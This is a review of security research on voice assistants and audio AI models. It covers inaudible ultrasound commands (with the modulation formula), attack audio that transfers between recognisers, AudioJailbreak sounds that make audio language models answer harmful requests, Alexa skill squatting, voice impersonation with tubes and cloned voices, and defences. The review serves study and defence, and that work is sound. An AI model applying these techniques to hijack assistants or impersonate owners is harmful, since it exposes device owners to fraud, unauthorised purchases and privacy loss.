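They also ran physical tests of distance, angle and overlapping speech, and trials with volunteers on the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone whose assistant can operate apps. They describe the physical results as evidence from individual cases, specific to the devices and settings they used, so the 69% doesn't measure how often strangers speaking near a phone would succeed. Whether a foreign-language command goes unnoticed also depends on who is in the room.

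### Inaudible commands

DolphinAttack, published in 2017, sends commands as ultrasound, at frequencies too high for people to hear. Bispham lists its targets as Siri, Alexa, Cortana and other assistants. The command x changes the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f:

s(t) = [1 + m · x(t)] · cos(2πft),

where m sets how strongly the command affects the tone. A perfect microphone would pick up only ultrasound, which the recogniser would then ignore. Real microphones distort their input slightly, and part of that distortion is proportional to s². Squaring s produces, among other things, a copy of x at ordinary speech frequencies. The microphone itself therefore creates the command that the recogniser transcribes.

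This ultrasound attack can reverse the usual results of file and physical tests. DeepSpeech accepts audio at 16,000 samples per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz, while ultrasound starts at about 20,000 hertz. A file at that rate can't contain the attack sound. Playing the sound near a real device is the only complete test, because the attack depends on the microphone, which a file test bypasses.

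Carlini and Wagner cite DolphinAttack as effective over the air, unlike their own attack. DolphinAttack also doesn't depend on the recogniser's weights, so retraining it wouldn't remove the weakness. A manufacturer could fix the weakness by changing the microphone or filtering the signal before it reaches the recogniser. Bispham also lists an attack on Google Home that delivered commands to the microphone with light instead of sound.

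### Transfer between models

An attacker who can't inspect a commercial product may compute a sound on an open model and play it to the product. Two recognisers can agree on nearly all ordinary speech and still respond differently to a tiny perturbation, because the perturbation is tuned to the parameters that one of them learned in training. Abdullah and colleagues concluded in a 2020 survey that attacks on speech systems almost never transfer from one system to another.

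In newer results, attack audio transfers better between recognisers, at least when the attacker's goal is modest. Liao and colleagues computed all their English attack clips on the small version of Whisper, which had a word error rate of 75% on them. On the same clips, a large version of Whisper had an error rate of 53%, and two recognisers with different designs, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, had rates of 40% and 42%. Most older attacks hardly affected HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The new method probably transfers better because it changes features of speech that many recognisers rely on.

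Getting a model to do something specific is harder. *AudioJailbreak* computed sounds on one audio language model to make it answer harmful requests, then gave them to other models as files. Between 11% and 20% of attempts worked against Mini-Omni, depending on which model the sounds were computed on, and at most 1.8% worked against Qwen2-Audio.

Some of the paper's higher transfer rates are based on very few requests, because the researchers excluded requests that worked without an attack. The rates for the model SALMONN are all consistent with only three remaining requests, so the highest rate, 100%, probably means three out of three.

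None of the transferred sounds got GPT-4o-Audio, a commercial model, to answer a harmful request. The sound meant to force refusals did work at least once in ten attempts for 13% to 34% of questions, depending on which open model the researchers had used. That sound began as a spoken instruction, so GPT-4o-Audio may sometimes have followed it because the words were still intelligible.

These findings are compatible with the survey's conclusion, because the attacks that transferred well were mostly untargeted, meaning that any wrong transcript counted as a success. A transfer rate for untargeted attacks is weak evidence of the risk of unauthorised commands.

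### How far playback, compression and updates protect

A company that makes voice assistants could reply that most attack sounds are fragile. Its customers don't feed files straight into the recogniser, the audio may be compressed on the way, and the company keeps changing the system. That is a fair criticism of tests that use only files, because Carlini and Wagner's attack stopped working altogether when the audio was played aloud.

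It is much weaker as a claim about security, because attackers can prepare for the conditions they expect. Carlini and Wagner accounted for MP3 compression and made sounds that survived it, and *AudioJailbreak* did the same for echoes. Sounds that survive these conditions are usually louder or more obvious. If testers report a physical attack as successful without asking people nearby what they heard, their results don't show how noticeable it was.

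Deliberate defences have a similar problem. Liao and colleagues tested several with English speech on the small version of Whisper. The table gives word error rates in per cent, so a low number means the defence worked. "Muting Whisper" is an earlier attack that makes the recogniser output no text, and VMI-FGSM is an earlier method of computing noise to add to a recording.

| Defence | Clean speech | Muting Whisper | VMI-FGSM | Attack by Liao and colleagues |
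|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 99.5 | 78.8 | 75.4 |
| Training on attack sounds | 5.7 | 6.1 | 30.3 | 71.3 |
| Removing high frequencies | 6.5 | 7.5 | 42.0 | 68.4 |
| WaveGuard, which transforms the audio | 6.8 | 7.6 | 55.4 | 57.0 |
| AudioPure, which regenerates the audio | 6.2 | 6.8 | 42.4 | 70.9 |

Muting Whisper is the strongest attack on the undefended recogniser but does almost no harm against any defence in the table. A developer who tested only with Muting Whisper would conclude that removing high frequencies had solved the problem. Even with those frequencies removed, the newest attack makes the recogniser get more than two thirds of the words wrong. The newest attack isn't always far ahead, since VMI-FGSM does almost as well against WaveGuard. Developers could presumably train recognisers to resist the newest attack too, but people would then look for other attacks.

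System updates broke about half of Bispham's working sounds within six months. But over the same period, 40 commands that had previously failed began to work, including 24 for "who am I", which had never worked in the pilot. The number of working commands in the set rose from 15 to 47, even though she counted previously failed commands only if the transcript was exact. An update can therefore disable a particular recording without making the assistant any safer. However, none of the wake-phrase imitations that had failed before began to work.

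An attacker can also recompute the audio quickly after an update if the new model is public. Liao and colleagues took about 10 seconds to compute each clip, and *AudioJailbreak* took about two and a half minutes. For a closed product, the attacker must again rely on transfer from another model or on trial and error, and each attempt over the air risks attracting attention.

The manufacturer's argument is therefore strongest against an attacker who must issue a particular command to a closed product through a loudspeaker without anyone noticing. None of the perturbations computed on a model in these tests met all four conditions. DolphinAttack can meet them because it exploits the microphone instead of the recogniser's learned weights, and Liu and colleagues' trials on a commercial phone suggest that disguised speech sometimes can too.

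Liu and colleagues propose a defence against their own attack. It separates overlapping sounds and checks whether the command came from the same speaker as the rest of the request. It detected attacks with up to 96% accuracy, but raised more false alarms when several people were talking. Because it is designed to detect a second voice, it may do little against an attack that alters the user's own speech, such as Liao and colleagues'. To find out how much a defence helps, a tester has to let the attacker compute new sounds with the defence switched on, play them in several rooms, and repeat the test after each update with both old and new sounds.

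## Human speech, cloned voices and incidents on deployed assistants

An attacker may be able to exploit an assistant without computing a special sound. Ordinary speech can open the wrong application if the assistant mishears it predictably, and a clone of the owner's voice can give a clear command that the assistant should refuse. Researchers have tried both on commercial assistants but have seldom tested the whole path from a voice in a room to an action on the live service.

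### Words that Alexa misheard predictably

Alexa runs third-party applications called skills, which users open by name, as in "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride". If Alexa regularly transcribes one skill's name as another word, an attacker can publish a skill under that word and receive users who asked for the original. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) call this skill squatting in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*.

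To find suitable words, the researchers used human recordings from the Nationwide Speech Project, which linguists had made to study American dialects. Sixty people, five men and five women from each of six regions, had read out 188 single words. The researchers sent the files to Alexa's live cloud service through a skill they had built, which returned the transcripts. Alexa didn't always transcribe the same file in the same way, so they sent each one 50 times and collected 572,319 transcripts.

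Alexa recognised 68.9% of the single words correctly. That would be a very low score for ordinary commands, but a word on its own has no context, and even a person needs context to tell "sail" from "sale".

Only predictable errors are useful for this attack. Alexa never transcribed "unadvised" correctly, but it produced 147 different wrong versions, so an attacker wouldn't know which name to register. It never transcribed "boil" correctly either, but it wrote "Boyle" 94.3% of the time.

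Alexa got 24 words (13%) wrong more than half of the time, and for each one, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the errors. Eight of these words were sound-alikes such as "sail". Another ten differed from the wrong answer by one speech sound, as when Alexa wrote "call" for "coal" or "lock" for "luck". For three, including "mill", which Alexa transcribed as "no", the researchers listened to the recordings and found no explanation.

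### From the wrong word to the wrong application

Kumar and colleagues separately tested whether a wrong transcript opens the wrong skill. They used half of the speakers to find 27 predictable errors, then built two skills for each error, one with the intended name and one with the misheard name. They submitted requests using the other speakers' recordings, five times per speaker, for about 150 requests for each pair of skills.

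The attacker's skill opened at least once in 150 requests for 25 of the 27 pairs, but that is a lenient definition of success. The average success rate across all 27 pairs, calculated from the published figures, is about 59%, and rates varied widely between pairs.

| Skill the user asked for | Attacker's skill | Requests that opened the attacker's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Call | 100% |
| Sail | Sale | 95.0% |
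| Luck | Lock | 81.9% |
| Full | Four | 26.8% |
| Main | Maine | 3.1% |
| Boil | Boyle | 0% |
| Loud | Louder | 0% |

The attack on "boil" never worked, even though the word had one of the most predictable transcription errors, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The attack on "loud" failed because Alexa heard "louder", a built-in command, and turned up the volume. A tester who looked only at transcripts would have expected both attacks to succeed.

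The researchers ran these tests in a private developer environment so that real users wouldn't open their skills by accident. They measured the mishearing on Alexa's live service, but only inferred that the wrong skill would open in the public store, which has many thousands of skill names.

They also tried to estimate how many existing skills an attacker could target. Only 31 skill names in the store contained one of the 24 words. They then built a model of which speech sounds Alexa confuses and used it to predict errors on 12,869 new words. The predictions were right for 3,606 of them, or 28%. The same model flagged 16,836 skills, 72% of the store, as possible targets. Because the model was so often wrong about single words, these skills are better treated as candidates than as known vulnerabilities.

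Alexa had evidently opened the wrong skill for some real users. A reviewer of Phish Geek, a skill about the rock band Phish, complained that it gave facts about fish, probably because Alexa had opened a different skill called Fish Geek. The researchers found eight suspicious pairs like this one but no clear evidence that anyone had created them on purpose.

An attacker could do more harm by imitating a bank. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) report that Alexa always preferred a skill named "Am X" to the genuine American Express skill, "Amex". They built a login prompt that looked nearly identical to the real one. A victim would still have to type a password, and the researchers didn't test how many people would.

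Amazon reviews skills before it publishes them, but *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, an analysis of 90,194 skills, found that a developer could publish under any company's name and change the skill's code after approval. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) tested a defence with both synthetic and human speech. The defence secured about 91% of the skills a user would need, but had a false acceptance rate of about 20%.

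Human recordings also revealed errors that a single synthetic voice would probably miss. The attack that relies on Alexa hearing "fade" as "feed" worked on 59.0% of requests from Mid-Atlantic speakers, compared with 14.7% overall. Each region had only ten speakers, so a few people could account for much of a regional difference. But Kumar and colleagues found significant differences for 8 of the 11 regional errors they tested and 10 of the 12 they had linked to men or women.

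The transcripts date from January 2018, so they don't show which words Alexa confuses now. Better recognition would presumably fix the error with "coal", but it wouldn't prevent a related attack described in the paper, which works because Alexa picks the skill with the longest matching name. Someone who says "open Sleep Sounds please" could get a skill that an attacker had named "Sleep Sounds please", even though Alexa transcribed every word correctly.

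### Changing a voice with a tube

People can also mislead a system about who is speaking. A speaker identification model compares a voice with those of enrolled users, and a second program may check that the sound comes from a live person rather than a loudspeaker or synthesiser. In *Tubes Among Us*, Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2022) got past both kinds of check by having people talk through plastic pipes.

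A tube strengthens sounds at its resonant frequency and at multiples of it. For a tube of length L and diameter d, open at both ends, the lowest resonant frequency is

f₀ = c / (2(L + 0.8d)),

where c is the speed of sound. A pipe about 41 centimetres long and 3.5 centimetres wide resonates at roughly 400 hertz. A program simulated how the attacker would sound through tubes of many sizes and looked for one that made the model name a different enrolled person. The attacker needed the model's scores for this search, but no recording of the victim.

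Fourteen people read 50 sentences in their normal voices so that the program could predict which impersonations would work. They then read the same sentences through three real tubes. On average, 61.6% of the predicted impersonations also worked live, with individual averages from 35% to 78%. For comparison, 12 of the participants watched videos of celebrities and tried to imitate them unaided, succeeding in 14 of 225 attempts (6.2%).

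The comparison favours the tubes. The researchers picked celebrities whom the tubes were already predicted to imitate, and the 61.6% leaves out every enrolled person for whom no tube worked in the simulation. An attacker who needs to break into a particular person's account therefore has much worse odds than one who would accept any account. On the larger of the two models, the average participant using a single tube could impersonate only 163 of 7,205 enrolled people. If 61.6% of those impersonations worked live, the chance of impersonating one particular victim would be about 1.4%. On the smaller model, where the average participant could impersonate 117 of 250 people, it would be about 29%.

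The live-speech checks did badly because their designers had assumed that attacks would come from machines. Ahmed and colleagues tested five detectors, each set to accept all the genuine recordings. The best detector accepted 77% of the recordings of people speaking through tubes. Training it on tube speech lowered this to 19%, or 22% for tubes not used in training.

People were harder to fool than the models. In a listening test, 63% of ratings described the tube recordings as unnatural, and only 16% of answers identified the attacker and the victim as the same person. People's ability to hear the difference may not help on an automated telephone line, where nobody is listening. However, the researchers used a sound-absorbing box and two research models, so the study doesn't show that the trick would work on a bank or a commercial assistant.

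### Commands spliced from someone's recordings

An attacker can impersonate an assistant's owner more directly by synthesising the command in the owner's voice. Alexa can give a skill a score of 0, 100, 200 or 300 for how closely a speaker matches a registered user, and the skill's developer decides what score to require. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (He, Kundu and Ahamad, 2024) tested whether a simple imitation could get the top score.

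One attack on Alexa cut real recordings into diphones, which run from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next, and joined them into commands such as "Alexa, ask Chevrolet to unlock my car". It didn't use a modern voice-cloning model. The recordings contained no such commands, just as an attacker might find only a podcast or a lecture. Alexa understood 169 of the 180 synthetic clips, which covered nine commands for each of 20 speakers. It gave the top match level to 19 of the speakers and the next level to the other.

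Those numbers came from a setup that differed from real use. For privacy reasons, the researchers registered each "owner" with speech from a neural synthesiser trained on that person's voice, so Alexa was comparing one artificial version of the voice with another. A profile recorded by the person might match the spliced commands better or worse. The sound also went digitally from a computer to Alexa's online test page, not through a loudspeaker and a room. The researchers' own skill received the commands and recorded the match level, so the commands did not make real payments or unlock real cars.

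The researchers also tested each profile with spliced commands in the voices of other people of the same sex. Alexa gave a match level of 100 or lower in 127 of 180 pairings, but at least 200 in the other 53, or 29%. The check responds to the speaker's voice, but a skill requiring only a medium match would accept many other speakers.

This looseness may explain why the attack needed so little of the victim's speech. When the victim supplied only 20% of the diphones and a stranger supplied the rest, about half of the commands still passed. He and colleagues estimate that 30 seconds of speech would achieve that success rate. But they tested incomplete recordings with only two commands, and they had chosen the strangers whose voices best matched other people's profiles.

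The 11 commands that Alexa misunderstood count as failures for the attacker, so a more accurate speech recogniser would have made the attack more successful.

### One owner's voice on three assistants

In *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants with real and synthetic voices*, Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues (2026) registered one person's voice on an Apple HomePod Mini, an Amazon Echo Show 5 and a Google Home Mini. They tested the devices by playing the sounds aloud from within a metre in a quiet living room.

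Before trying any clones, the researchers had two people split a command, with one saying the wake phrase, such as "Hey Google", and the other making the request. When the owner said the wake phrase, the other person could get private information. When the other person said it, the device refused sensitive requests. All three assistants evidently checked the voice only during the wake phrase, so an attacker had to imitate only a word or two.

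A recording of the owner's wake phrase worked on all three devices, although the HomePod accepted it only when the researchers played it slightly faster than normal. They consider this a minor threat because a clean recording is hard to get. It is hard for a stranger to get one, but a guest or relative could easily make one.

A generic synthetic voice never passed as the owner. The results for clones depended on both the device and the synthesiser.

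| Cloning tool | Speech used to make the clone | Apple HomePod | Amazon Alexa | Google Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV2TTS | 13 seconds | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| Coqui XTTS v2 | 14 seconds | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| PlayHT | About 90 seconds | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Resemble.AI | Set phrases | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Resemble.AI was the only tool that fooled every device. According to the paper's description of the method, the tool required the owner to read particular phrases, which an attacker could get only with the victim's help or by splicing recordings. But according to its conclusion, any recording would do. The attack on the HomePod is far easier if a recorded talk is enough.

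Each result is based on at least ten trials, and the paper reports only "accepted" or "refused". If a device accepted a clip in all ten trials, its true acceptance rate is probably above 74%, and if it refused all ten, the rate is probably below 26% (both with 95% confidence, if the trials are independent). An attacker who could retry might therefore still succeed with a clip that the table lists as refused.

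The researchers also report longer runs of 50 trials per voice, with a handful of errors. They don't say which device they used, and their percentages for the clones fit 100 trials better than 50. The study would need more owners to show how well the attack works on other people, since further trials with the same clips wouldn't show that.

In an online listening game, players identified PlayHT's voice as artificial only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for Resemble.AI's. The HomePod nevertheless rejected PlayHT's voice and accepted Resemble.AI's, because it checks whether a voice sounds like the owner's, not whether it sounds human.

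The two studies of cloned voices partly fill each other's gaps. The study by He and colleagues tested 20 voices without a loudspeaker, while Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues tested one voice with a loudspeaker and a real owner's profile. Alexa accepted imitations in both, so there is no sign that Amazon tightened the check between the two studies. Some of the newer study's results may be older than its June 2026 publication date suggests, because the HomePod ran software version 16.6, which Apple released in 2023, although the Coqui tool was a version from November 2025.

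### Advertisements, broadcasts and accidental activation

In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a television advertisement in which an actor said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Viewers' Google Home speakers read out an encyclopaedia entry about the burger until Google blocked the response. The company meant to activate other people's devices, but it stole nothing and did not need to disguise the command.

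Kumar and colleagues mention two accidents in their 2019 article. In San Diego, a news programme's report about a girl who had used an Echo to buy a dollhouse caused viewers' speakers to order dollhouses. In Oregon, an Echo recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the owner's contacts. The article gives no source for either story, so it is unclear how many orders went through.

Incidents like these show that the whole path from loudspeaker to answer can work. In the Burger King case, a television played the words in an ordinary room, where no researcher had set the distance or reduced the background noise. The device's microphone picked them up, the wake-word detector triggered, and the assistant answered.

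An incident can't show how often assistants respond to a sound, because nobody knows how many devices picked it up and did nothing. Suppose 20 households complain that a broadcast triggered their device. That is 10% of the devices within earshot if there were 200, but only 0.1% if there were 20,000. The true share could be higher in either case, because some owners will have been out of the room or not bothered to complain.

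Measuring how often smart speakers activate by accident requires controlled playback. In 2020, Schönherr and colleagues played television programmes, news and other speech to 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers. They found hundreds of accidental triggers, sounds that activated a speaker although nobody had said its wake word. "Election", for example, could activate Alexa. Because the researchers controlled what they played, they could compare devices and replay a clip to see whether it activated a speaker again. A household's rate of accidental triggers would still depend on what it watches, how loudly, and where the speaker stands.

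Accidental triggers and the Burger King advertisement need different remedies. A better wake-word detector would ignore "election" but still respond to an actor who clearly says "OK Google". The Oregon incident probably began with an accidental trigger, since the owner had not asked to send a message. In that case, Alexa must also have misheard the conversation as a command, so a better recogniser could have prevented the incident.

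### Commands that the assistant understood correctly

In the Burger King and dollhouse cases, and in nearly all the successful tests with cloned voices, the speech was plain and the assistant recognized it correctly. The assistant had no reliable check on whether the speaker had permission to give the command, a weakness that would remain even if the word error rate were zero.

Leaving out the check is reasonable for some requests. Guests need to be able to ask about the weather or play music, and all three assistants in the living-room tests were designed to allow this. The same policy lets a television advertisement trigger a query about a hamburger, which is annoying but does little damage.

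Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues found that Alexa, with no voice registered, completed an Amazon purchase without asking for confirmation on a phone. The weakness in the dollhouse story was therefore still present on a much newer device. Amazon sends the goods to the registered address, which limits what a thief could gain, and the owner can return them. Google Home, also with no voice registered, revealed personal information about the user's contacts, and that disclosure can't be undone.

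Registering a voice gives some protection against strangers and generic synthetic speech, but the assistant checks the voice only during the wake phrase. Manufacturers could check it throughout the command, which would stop a guest from finishing a sentence the owner had begun. This would do little against a cloned voice, because a synthesiser can produce the whole command as easily as the wake phrase.

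Another option, which the living-room study recommends, is to look for signs of synthesis. A good detector might well have caught that study's clones. But Nguyen and colleagues fooled such detectors by rewording the text, and the people with tubes passed because they were live speakers. Detecting synthetic voices would also not have helped against Burger King's actor, whose voice was human.

Confirmation on a second device doesn't depend on the voice. The HomePod needed the owner's iPhone nearby for many sensitive requests, so an attacker whose clone passed the voice check gained little while the owner and the phone were out. The nearby-phone requirement may protect less well when the owner is asleep and the phone is charging in the next room. Requiring someone to unlock the phone and approve the request would fix this, but would make voice control less convenient.

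Testers can check for missing authentication with almost any clear voice, including a basic synthetic one. They register an owner, then use another voice to request a purchase or a private detail. The assistant fails the test if it places the order or reveals the information, whether the unregistered voice is human or synthetic.
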